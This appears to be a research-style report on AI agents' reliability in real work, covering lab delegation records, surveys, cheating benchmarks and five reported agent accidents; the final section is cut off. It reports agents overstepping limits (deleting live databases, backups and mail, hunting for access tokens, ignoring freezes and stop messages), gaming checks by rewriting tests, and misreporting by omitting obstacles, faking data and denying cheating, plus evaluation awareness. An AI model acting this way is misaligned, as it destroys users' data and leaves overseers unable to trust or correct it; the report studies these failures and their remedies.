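### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

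OpenAI published its first detailed figures in September 2026, in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, and updated them in November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. In October, its agents finished an estimated 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without anyone stepping in. In March they had finished 23%. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

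Success also depended on the kind of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives success rates for 1 August to 18 October of 79% for monitoring training runs (the long computations that produce a model) and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users. Serving code is probably harder because it has to be correct and fast on expensive hardware. Failures in monitoring could still be more dangerous, because tests may catch faulty serving code before anyone uses it, while a monitoring agent that overlooks a fault can let a run waste days of computing. The 79% figure doesn't show how many failures were missed faults rather than false alarms.

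Researchers rely heavily on these agents anyway. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October, 62% more than in September. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. Researchers also complained about the agents' judgement and about "AI slop". Agents that fail more than half the time on longer tasks can still be this valuable if researchers can discard the failures.

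Some of the evidence doesn't depend on grading the agents' work. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team ended its office hours, presumably because researchers were getting enough help from agents.

### How OpenAI judged success

For the September report, OpenAI used what it calls an agentic classifier, an AI system that examined the researchers' sessions and judged whether each task had succeeded. The reported success rate excludes tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are uncertain, the reported rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. The classifier could also miss a fault that appeared only weeks later.

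In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. The November rates count only tasks that agents finished unaided, so they understate what a researcher and an agent can finish together.

OpenAI updated its method for the comparison between March and October and cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegated. Suppose agents succeed on 80% of three-hour debugging tasks and 20% of three-hour design tasks. If debugging rose from 5% to 43% of requests, the overall success rate would double from 23% to 46% without any improvement in the agents.

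The records could also understate how much the agents improved, because OpenAI found that researchers were delegating more high-level work over time, and that work may have been harder. Agents probably did improve, since they also got much better on fixed benchmarks over the same months, but the records can't show by how much. Testing October's agents on March's requests would separate the agents' improvement from the change in the work.

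### Google's and Anthropic's records

Google has begun to publish similar data on its own use of agents with Gemini 4 Argon, a model it released in October. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that agents are automating some parts of AI research with people still involved, but that AI has not significantly accelerated the research process as a whole.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents a different measure, the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude leads. Anthropic offers it as a way for the public to follow how far AI is building its own successors. Claude leads a task if it does most of the work from a broad prompt while a person supervises. In August 2026, Claude led 26% of the work, weighted by human working time, up from less than 1% in February.

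*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic measured automation in its internal AI research and development. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records and messages and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of work, and a separate Claude evaluator rated how automated it was. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

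The 26% is not a success rate, because whether an agent or a person led a task doesn't show whether the agent made mistakes. The rating also depends on one Claude model's judgement of another's work.

In August, Anthropic's monitoring system blocked roughly one in 47,000 agent decisions, out of more than a billion. This rate doesn't measure how reliable the agents were, because the system looks for dangerous actions and would let through a harmless-looking command that produced the wrong result. A second system examines finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which only about 50 reach a human reviewer.

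### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

The technology writer Ramez Naam used OpenAI's and Google's records to check time horizons inferred from benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, and Naam converted these scores into METR-style horizons. At 80% success, this gave the ratios mentioned earlier, 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

Naam also estimated an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the leading model on 1 September. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes and 9 minutes. The smaller ratios are fairer because they compare each company's records with benchmark estimates for matching models.

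METR's formula gives a similar result when applied to OpenAI's published rates. Taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths in the two bands gives these horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon more than doubled, while the 80% horizon barely changed. Naam likewise found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than forecast from METR's trend. But the calculation uses only two success rates a month, both for tasks much longer than 16 minutes. If October's rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes, and at 37% it would have been 10 minutes.

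### How much survives the objections

One of Naam's three objections to the comparison is that the Epoch index may be the wrong starting point. If Naam used the same 12-minute figure throughout, the benchmark estimate for OpenAI's models was about 6.6 hours. METR's reported working-week horizon implies roughly four to seven hours at an 80% success rate, so the gap would be 20 to 35 times. Both estimates are extrapolations, but using a different index probably wouldn't eliminate the gap.

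Another objection is that some of the delegated tasks may be impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to fix an experiment that can't work, or to use data it isn't allowed to open. Benchmark designers try to remove such tasks. If one in five of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, the same formula would give an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes on the rest, still a ninth of 6.6 hours. To close the gap completely, agents would need to succeed on roughly 80% of the possible tasks in the four-to-eight-hour band. They finished 35% of all tasks in that band, so more than half of the tasks would have to be impossible.

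Anthropic might also be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, which would make those two companies' records a poor guide to the best agents. But that wouldn't explain why OpenAI's and Google's models do so much worse in daily use than on benchmarks. In ShellBench, Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models scored almost the same, though Anthropic may use stronger models internally.

Anthropic hasn't published comparable success rates, so its records can't settle the question. METR saw some of Anthropic's internal data and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to protect information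 that could speed up other developers. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible.

The two sides measure human time differently, and this may matter more than any of these objections. METR times newcomers, so if OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the code, OpenAI's tasks will look shorter than METR's tasks of the same difficulty. In the earlier example of the accountant's ledger, that difference alone changed the time by a factor of 12. OpenAI also counts a task as unaided only if nobody intervened, though a researcher may intervene because they have changed their mind.

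The ratio of 33 is therefore too uncertain to use as a conversion factor. But real requests are messier than benchmark tasks, so an agent left unattended for several hours will probably still fail much more often than its benchmark horizon suggests.

Records of use and fixed tests don't always measure the same thing, even when both report time horizons. In its *Economic Index* report of January 2026, Anthropic measured how Claude's success varied with the length of users' tasks, but warned that the resulting effective time horizons might differ from those in a study with a consistent set of tasks. Users choose what to ask, and in a conversation they can split up a long job or correct a mistake before the next step.

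### What users let agents do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions to study the actions agents take outside the company. The interactions came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and from the interface that other developers use to build on Anthropic's models. Software engineering made up about half of those developers' agent activity. Only 0.8% of their agents' actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

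Even a small share of irreversible actions can affect many tasks. If each action had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, 55% of 100-action tasks would include at least one. Such actions probably cluster in certain jobs, so fewer tasks would include one, but some would include many. Claude judged reversibility from the record of each action, and it couldn't always tell what happened next. For example, editing a file looks reversible, but its effects may not be if another program reads the file and makes a payment before anyone corrects it.

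About 73% of the actions appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions or a required approval. The record is therefore weak evidence of what agents would do without restrictions or supervision.

New Claude Code users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving every action to watching and stepping in when something looked wrong. That works for code, which they can usually restore, but it is too slow to stop a bank transfer that settles immediately.

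Agents also worked for longer without stopping. The longest 0.1% of Claude Code's uninterrupted turns lasted at least 25 minutes in October 2025 and at least 45 minutes in January 2026. The increase was fairly smooth across model releases, so better models probably don't explain all of it. Some users may have become more willing to let the agent work without interrupting it.

Users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, have also begun to give it longer tasks. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of individual users who requested at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. More than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. These figures count requests, so they are a better measure of users' confidence in the agents than of the agents' results.

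Companies that build agents for their own operations have been more cautious. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 306 practitioners and studied 20 deployments in detail. It found that 68% of the agents in production took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. Reliability was the developers' biggest challenge, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the agents' work.

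A ten-step limit makes sense because errors accumulate. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes ten in a row without an error about 90% of the time. Stopping there also gives a person a chance to catch an error before later steps build on it. The survey is a year old, and companies have probably relaxed some of these limits since.

### What workers and users report

Surveys reach people whose employers publish no records. *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reports a July survey conducted with the polling company Ipsos, which asked 1,106 employed adults about ten common work tasks. The questions covered all kinds of AI, including chatbots. One in five respondents said AI now did all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. The most common such task was analysing data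 (7.1% of respondents), followed by reading work documents and maintaining records.

Full delegation was still rare. Among people whose jobs include designing computer systems or software, 57% used AI for that work, but only 10% had AI do all or nearly all of it. For every other task, the share who delegated this much was below 7%.

Workers used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits, including 6% with no changes. They substantially reworked or mostly redid 5%. Epoch AI warns that the amount of editing doesn't directly measure quality. A worker may rewrite a correct paragraph to suit a client's taste, or pass on a wrong total without noticing it. Unnoticed errors matter more in high-stakes work, but workers can't report them in a survey.

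About one in six AI-assisted tasks took longer than before, whether AI did part of the task or nearly all of it. Workers may have spent some of the extra time checking and fixing the output, but they may also have chosen to do the task more often or more thoroughly. Workers reported saving time in 53% of cases when AI did most or all of a task, and in 37% when it did only part.

For *What 81,000 people want from AI* (2026), Anthropic also used an AI interviewer to ask roughly 80,000 Claude users around the world what worried them about AI. Unreliability was the most common concern, raised by about 27% of them, ahead of jobs and the economy. The respondents had chosen both to use Claude and to be interviewed, so they don't represent the public. Still, the finding shows that unreliability is the most common worry even among people who use a model often enough to volunteer for an interview about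 it.

### The tasks people keep for themselves

People tend to delegate what they expect an agent to do well, so a record of delegated work doesn't measure how well the agent would do on other tasks. Suppose a firm has 100 tasks, and its agent could complete 40 of them. The staff know the agent well and give it 30 tasks, and it completes 24. Its recorded success rate is 80%, but it would complete only 16 of the other 70, or 23%. A manager who trusted the 80% and handed over all 100 tasks would get 60 failures instead of six.

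The 80% is still the right figure for a firm that keeps choosing tasks in the same way. It includes the staff's skill at choosing tasks, which a benchmark doesn't measure. Experienced users may get good results from an unreliable agent mainly because they know what not to give it, and a new employee with the same agent could do much worse.

Records also contain the least evidence about high-stakes actions, because people are slow to delegate work they can't undo. If 0.8% of an agent's actions are irreversible, a log of 10,000 actions contains only about 80 such actions. Even if all 80 were independent and went well, a firm could say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 4% of irreversible actions go wrong. The other 9,920 would add little evidence, because an agent that edits files correctly may still send a payment to the wrong account.

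A firm can reduce the selection problem by giving the agent a random sample of all the firm's tasks, including ones the staff would normally keep, and holding back the results until a person has checked them. Comparing the agent's work with the staff's on the same tasks would also show the human error rate, which none of these records or surveys measures.

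## Tests of broken rules, shortcuts and misleading reports

Workers can't report errors they haven't noticed, and an agent's account of its work can make errors harder to notice. An agent that can't open a client's bank statement might stop and say so, or it might guess the missing figures and report the accounts as finished. Both count as failures in a success rate, but in the second case the client may learn of the error from the tax office.

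Suppose again that a correct result gains $10, an undetected error loses $10,000, and a failure the agent reports costs $5 of somebody's time. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and reports all but one in 1,000 of its failures earns about $7.50 a task, while one that succeeds 99% of the time but reports none of its failures loses about $90 a task.

Some agents also pass a check without doing the work. For example, a coding agent asked to fix a program that fails a test can rewrite the test instead. Researchers call this reward hacking, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. METR found cheating in at least 16% of successful runs on the hardest tasks, according to the news site Forkast. Counting those runs would inflate the success rate, and a company that relied on the same automatic check would accept the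 work.

### Gray Swan's cheating rates

The security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests, on 1 December 2026. It includes a benchmark of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and that the company runs each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring program, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one example, an agent had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

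| Model | Average share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The differences between neighbouring models may be due to chance. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But chance can't explain the gap between the top and bottom of the table.

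Each rate is an average over the 25 scenarios, so an agent that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score only 4%. Gray Swan also publishes results for each environment, so a firm can check the ones closest to its own work.

Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, under a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. It is developing 12 more benchmarks with Nvidia, which makes some of the models Gray Swan tests. The partnership doesn't seem to have led to a good score for Nvidia, since InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) lists Nvidia's open model among the worst for cheating. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them, but this also makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether a scenario was fair.

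### What agents leave out of their reports

An agent that breaks fewer rules can still give less complete reports of its work. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026, it said that they took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra had. In two tests, however, the new models more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

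Suppose a manager asks an agent to check 12 months of expense claims against bank statements, and the statement for June is missing. If the agent checks the other 11 months correctly but doesn't mention June, the manager will assume the agent checked all 12, even if every sentence in its report is true.

OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions. But those instructions are part of the scaffold, so a firm with its own scaffold would have to write similar ones and test them by deliberately removing a file.

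Asking an agent afterwards whether it cheated is not a dependable check. In July the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results for five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). AISI counted an attempt as cheating if the model went outside the permitted scope or took an action the rules explicitly prohibited. It had not prompted any model to cheat. It used another AI model to search the records for cheating, and it treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because that model may have missed some cases.

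Knowing the rule didn't always help either. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out anyway.

A record of an agent's actions is better evidence than the agent's own summary. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases in which an agent overstepped its authority and deceived somebody. In five cases, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. In the expenses example, a list of the files the agent opened would show that it never read the June statement.

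### Unsafe, contradictory and impossible requests

Agents can also do harm by carrying out a request they should have questioned. *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025), a study from the University of California, Riverside, and Microsoft, tested nine models on 90 such tasks on a simulated desktop computer. The study calls this fault blind goal-directedness, meaning that the agent pursues a goal whether or not it is safe, sensible or possible.

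| What was wrong with the request | Example | Agent set out to do it | Agent did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The context made it harmful | Share meeting notes that also contain private remarks | 81.1% | 52.5% |
| Important details were missing | Run "a script" that tidies a folder, when the folder holds two scripts and the wrong one deletes the files | 74.0% | 42.6% |
| It was contradictory or impossible | Protect confidential files by giving every user full access to them | 87.4% | 28.9% |
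| All tasks | | 80.8% | 41.3% |

The study's headline figure of about 80% is the share of tasks in which the agent's reasoning or actions showed that it meant to carry out the harmful action. Agents actually did so in about 41% of tasks. Some of the difference comes from requests that nobody could complete, such as creating a 20,000 GB partition on a 54 GB disk, and some comes from lack of skill. The small model Llama 3.2 11B set out to do the wrong thing in 88.8% of tasks but managed it in only 17.7%, so a more capable model with the same tendency would do more damage.

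Neither figure estimates how often agents do this in ordinary work, because Shayegani and colleagues wrote every task to provoke the fault, tested the tasks on several agents, and revised them until they reliably provoked it. A language model judged the results. People also labelled 48 of the runs, and they saw no bad intention in about one in 11 of the cases where the model had found one, so the 80% may be a little high.

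Instructions reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. When the researchers told agents to pause before each step and consider whether to go on, Claude Opus 4's rate of bad intentions fell from 63.3% to 21.1%. Some agents recognised a risk and went ahead anyway. For example, o4-mini wrote that giving every user access to the files was insecure and named a safer setting, then typed the insecure command.

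The newest models in the study, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, are from 2025. A related test suggests that at least one developer has made progress since then. OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks and recorded whether they went beyond the targets they were allowed to use. Without the safeguards OpenAI adds to its products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI also says Astra waits for the user's input on consequential decisions, which would help when a request leaves out something important.

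A model that never cheats on one set of tasks may still cheat on harder ones. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. Thaman suggests that current training suppresses cheating only when the model can solve the task honestly.

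Removing the shortcuts worked better than relying on the model to resist them. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, simple changes to the environment cut cheating by 5.7 percentage points, or 88%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% of attempts to 0.8%. Agents completed just as many tasks as before. A software company could similarly make its test files read-only, so that an agent can run the tests but not rewrite them.

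### Why teams of agents check less

Some companies divide a job among several agents, and each agent may then rely on the others to keep the overall job safe. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a project manager divided the work among eight coders. Every agent in a team ran on the same Claude model.

In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It couldn't do both, because treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The agents had to choose between going over budget and failing to treat patients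 who would die.

Teams of agents missed more patients than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams, a difference of about 16 or 17 of the 28 patients. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, about 5 for Opus 4.1, and about 1 for Sonnet 4.6. But more capable models didn't always have larger gaps. In a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points.

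The coders tended to stay within their own parts of the program. Teams tested the complete program and noticed harmful results less often than single agents did, and they were less likely to fix the ones they noticed. Social psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. Across the five models, teams scored 24 points below single agents on the sepsis task, but only 4 points below after Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for those three behaviours. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7, so the gap probably has other causes too.

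Several obvious remedies didn't reliably work. Teams still fell short when agents reviewed one another's code, even when told to look for safety problems. In the sepsis task, telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety didn't close the gap with single agents. The most effective remedy was having the project manager write a safety specification and putting one coder in charge of safety, with permission to change any file. This brought teams back to the level of single agents in the sepsis task with every model, but in the news task it only partly worked with Opus 4.6.

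Teams of 11 or 12 agents also wrote consulting proposals. With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams' proposals scored worse on ethics than a single agent's, but they scored better than the single agent's once an independent ethics lead was added. The researchers tested only Anthropic's models, on kinds of work where an earlier study had found that teams behaved less safely. Their results are therefore better evidence about which remedies to try than about how large the difference would be in another company's team.

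Agents in a team may also copy one another's shortcuts. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six models and more than 20,000 agents. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. On a new problem with no earlier work to copy, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. A team's scaffold should therefore remove rejected cheats from the shared record.

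### From staged tests to ordinary work

Test designers choose situations that offer a shortcut, but most office tasks may not offer one. Suppose one task in 50 does. An agent that cheats on 4.1% of those would cheat on about eight in every 10,000 tasks. That would just meet a 99.9% standard if the agent made no other mistakes. An agent that cheated at Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate would do so on about 126 in every 10,000. Few firms know how many of their tasks offer a shortcut, so these tests are more useful for comparing models than for predicting a failure rate.

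Unclear instructions can make an agent look worse than it is. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated a test in which GPT-6 Astra is asked to show its own ability at chess and has access to a chess program. Astra used the program in all 20 games and never disclosed it. Hoang then added a definition of "your own ability" that ruled out outside help, and Astra didn't use the program in any of five attempts. A model trained to use tools could reasonably have read the original instructions as allowing them. Astra should still have mentioned the program, because anyone reading the results would have overestimated how well it plays on its own.

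A model that recognises a test can behave better in it than in real use. Transformer, an AI news publication, reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator with early access to Astra, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests "do not provide substantial evidence" about the model's alignment either way. OpenAI reported more signs of this awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra, which has the lowest cheating rate on Gray Swan's tracker, at 0.8%. That rate could still be accurate, but a firm should check it against records of the agent's real work.

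Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the view that cheating on trivial tasks signals worse trouble where the stakes are higher. Faisal cites research Anthropic published in August that found that models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. This research supports the view for models trained that way, but it doesn't show how much a difference between 1% and 4% on Gray Swan's test matters for a bank or a hospital.

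Complaints from users give a different picture of which faults are common. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified public reports of agents misbehaving. A language model labelled 43% of them as overeagerness and only 6% as reward hacking, and rated 3.4% as causing irreversible or critical harm. The collection can't show how often either fault occurs, because it doesn't count the tasks that went well. It probably also understates reward hacking, since a user is more likely to notice a deleted folder than a rewritten test.

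## Reported accidents

Users, companies and journalists have described some agent accidents in enough detail to show how a mistake led to a loss. The five below happened between July 2025 and April 2026. They involved a software entrepreneur, a cloud provider, an AI researcher, a cryptocurrency wallet and a firm that serves car-rental companies.

### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with the coding platform Replit's AI agent, which could change both the app's code and its live database. Lemkin had declared a freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing, but it ran commands that wiped the database. The lost data included records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025).

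When questioned, the agent wrote that it had "panicked" and called the deletion a "catastrophic failure of judgment", according to SFist (2025). Such explanations are weak evidence of what caused an action, because a language model writes them after the event. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page reports that the agent also produced fake data and test results and wrongly told Lemkin that the deletion was irreversible.

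Lemkin tried Replit's rollback feature anyway and got the data back, as Vanlightly recounts. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already said a rollback would reverse database changes, so Lemkin could have checked the agent's claim. Replit's chief executive apologised. The company then separated test databases from live ones and made rollbacks safer, according to Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*.

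A better model would have been more likely to obey the freeze, but separate databases would have prevented the loss whatever the model did, because the agent could have deleted only a test copy.

### Amazon's 13-hour outage

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a system that shows customers their spending. Kiro normally needs approval from two people, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage tied to AI coding assistant’s mistake* (2026), but it had inherited an engineer's elevated permissions, and a configuration error gave it more access than intended. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment" and that the interruption lasted 13 hours. Neither Amazon nor the newspaper's sources have described what Kiro reported at the time.

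Amazon blamed user error, specifically the misconfigured access, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It said the outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. It has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. TechTarget noted that the company neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment.

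The two accounts are compatible. Misconfigured access explains why the agent could delete the environment, but not why it chose such a drastic repair. A better model might have chosen a less drastic one. With the intended permissions, two people would have seen the change before the agent made it, though they might have approved it.

### A researcher's deleted mail

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest what to archive or delete from her main inbox. She told it to do nothing until she approved. The agent, which could delete mail and run commands on her Mac mini, began deleting emails in bulk. One command included the note "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15". Yue sent three messages from her phone telling it to stop, but it continued until she ran to the computer and shut it down. Particle.news' *Meta AI Safety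 Director Says OpenClaw Agent Deleted Hundreds of Emails* reports that the agent later acknowledged breaking her instruction and apologised.

Willison quotes Yue's explanation that her inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the scaffold replaces the earlier part of a long conversation with a shorter summary. The summary left out her instruction. The same set-up had worked well on a test inbox that was probably too small to trigger compaction and so reveal the problem. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue had also deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, though she thought she might have missed something.

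Gmail normally keeps deleted messages in its trash for 30 days, so Yue could probably have restored most of the mail. These accounts don't mention any change to OpenClaw afterwards.

No model can follow an instruction that is missing from its input. The agent may also not have received the stop messages until its current run ended, in which case a better model wouldn't have obeyed those either. A better set-up would probably have prevented the loss. The agent needed only read access to the mail to make suggestions, and the scaffold could have repeated Yue's instruction after each compaction.

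### An emptied wallet

Lobstar Wilde is an agent that Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, built to trade cryptocurrency and post on X. ForkLog reports that Pash gave it $50,000 and told it to make $1 million. Strangers then created a token named after the agent and gave the agent 5% of the supply. In February 2026, a user asked the agent for about $320 in cryptocurrency, supposedly to treat an uncle's tetanus.

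The agent controlled the whole wallet and had no limit on payment size. In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, Pash explains that a session reset had erased the agent's memory of the tokens it had already been given. The agent bought about $300 worth of tokens to send, checked its balance only after the purchase, and sent the entire balance, about 52 million tokens. It later posted that it had meant to send only a small sum.

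Pash valued the tokens at $450,000. Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* values them at $250,000 and reports that the recipient could sell them for only about $40,000 because there were too few buyers. The article found no sign that anyone had reversed the payment and no details of new safeguards. The blockchain company Edge & Node says the incident may have been a marketing stunt, since the token's price rose by more than 30% as the story spread.

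If Pash's account is right, a better model might have detected that 52 million tokens were worth far more than $320. A $500 limit on each payment would have blocked the transfer whether or not the model detected this.

### PocketOS's database and backups

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it ran into a problem with login credentials. The company's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, and searched for an access token that would let it do so.

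The agent found a token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave full access to the company's account with its cloud host, Railway. The agent then used a single request to delete the live database and the backups stored with it, which took nine seconds. When asked why, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. It also listed the rules it had broken, including one against destructive commands that the user hadn't requested.

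The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding newer bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered all the data.

Crane blamed Cursor for failing to enforce its own safety rules, and Railway for deleting data without confirmation and issuing tokens with unlimited access. Railway's Abdelwahab replied in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that the company hadn't made it obvious which one to choose. When a customer deleted a volume on Railway's website, the company waited 48 hours before erasing it, but the programming interface that the agent used erased volumes immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to that interface.

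Opus 4.6 was one of the most capable models available, and a better one might have checked before deleting. But people make the same mistake. Eleven days earlier, another Railway customer, antjanlaban (2026), described in *Postgress volume lost* how they had deleted the wrong volume through the same interface while trying to fix a fault. They didn't mention an agent. The 48-hour delay would have given both customers time to recover their data.

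### Four causes

| Accident | Excessive permissions | Instruction lost or overridden | False belief | Missing barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Access to the live database | Ignored the freeze | None known before the deletion | Nothing enforced the freeze |
| Amazon | An engineer's elevated access | None known | None known | The usual two approvals didn't apply |
| Yue's mail | Could delete as well as read | Lost in compaction | None known | Nothing required her approval |
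| Lobstar Wilde | The whole wallet | None known | That it held only the tokens it had just bought | No payment limit |
| PocketOS | A token for the whole account | Broke a rule against destructive commands | That the deletion would affect only staging | Immediate deletion |

All five accidents in the table involved excessive permissions and a missing barrier, but these aren't necessarily the most common causes of agent errors. If an agent tries to delete a database without permission, the attempt fails and there is no accident to report. Still, in all five cases somebody could have prevented the loss, or made it much less likely, without improving the model.

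It is also easier to call an agent's permissions excessive after an accident. If Yue had approved the agent's suggestions, it would have needed permission to delete mail to carry them out. Requiring a person's approval before the agent acts is more useful here than withholding the permission. Ordinary software has to enforce that requirement, because the agent can't be relied on to ask, as Operator showed when it bought eggs without confirmation.

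A better model would most reduce ignored instructions and false beliefs, but both kinds of error have continued. In September 2026 Claude Code deleted about 48,000 project files in 103 seconds, although the user had told it to change only a test copy. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, attributes the deletion to a Windows directory junction, a link that makes one folder's contents appear inside another. In November Claude deleted law professor William Baude's syllabus and a year of his lecture notes while renumbering pages. He recovered them through Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*.

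### What accident reports can't show

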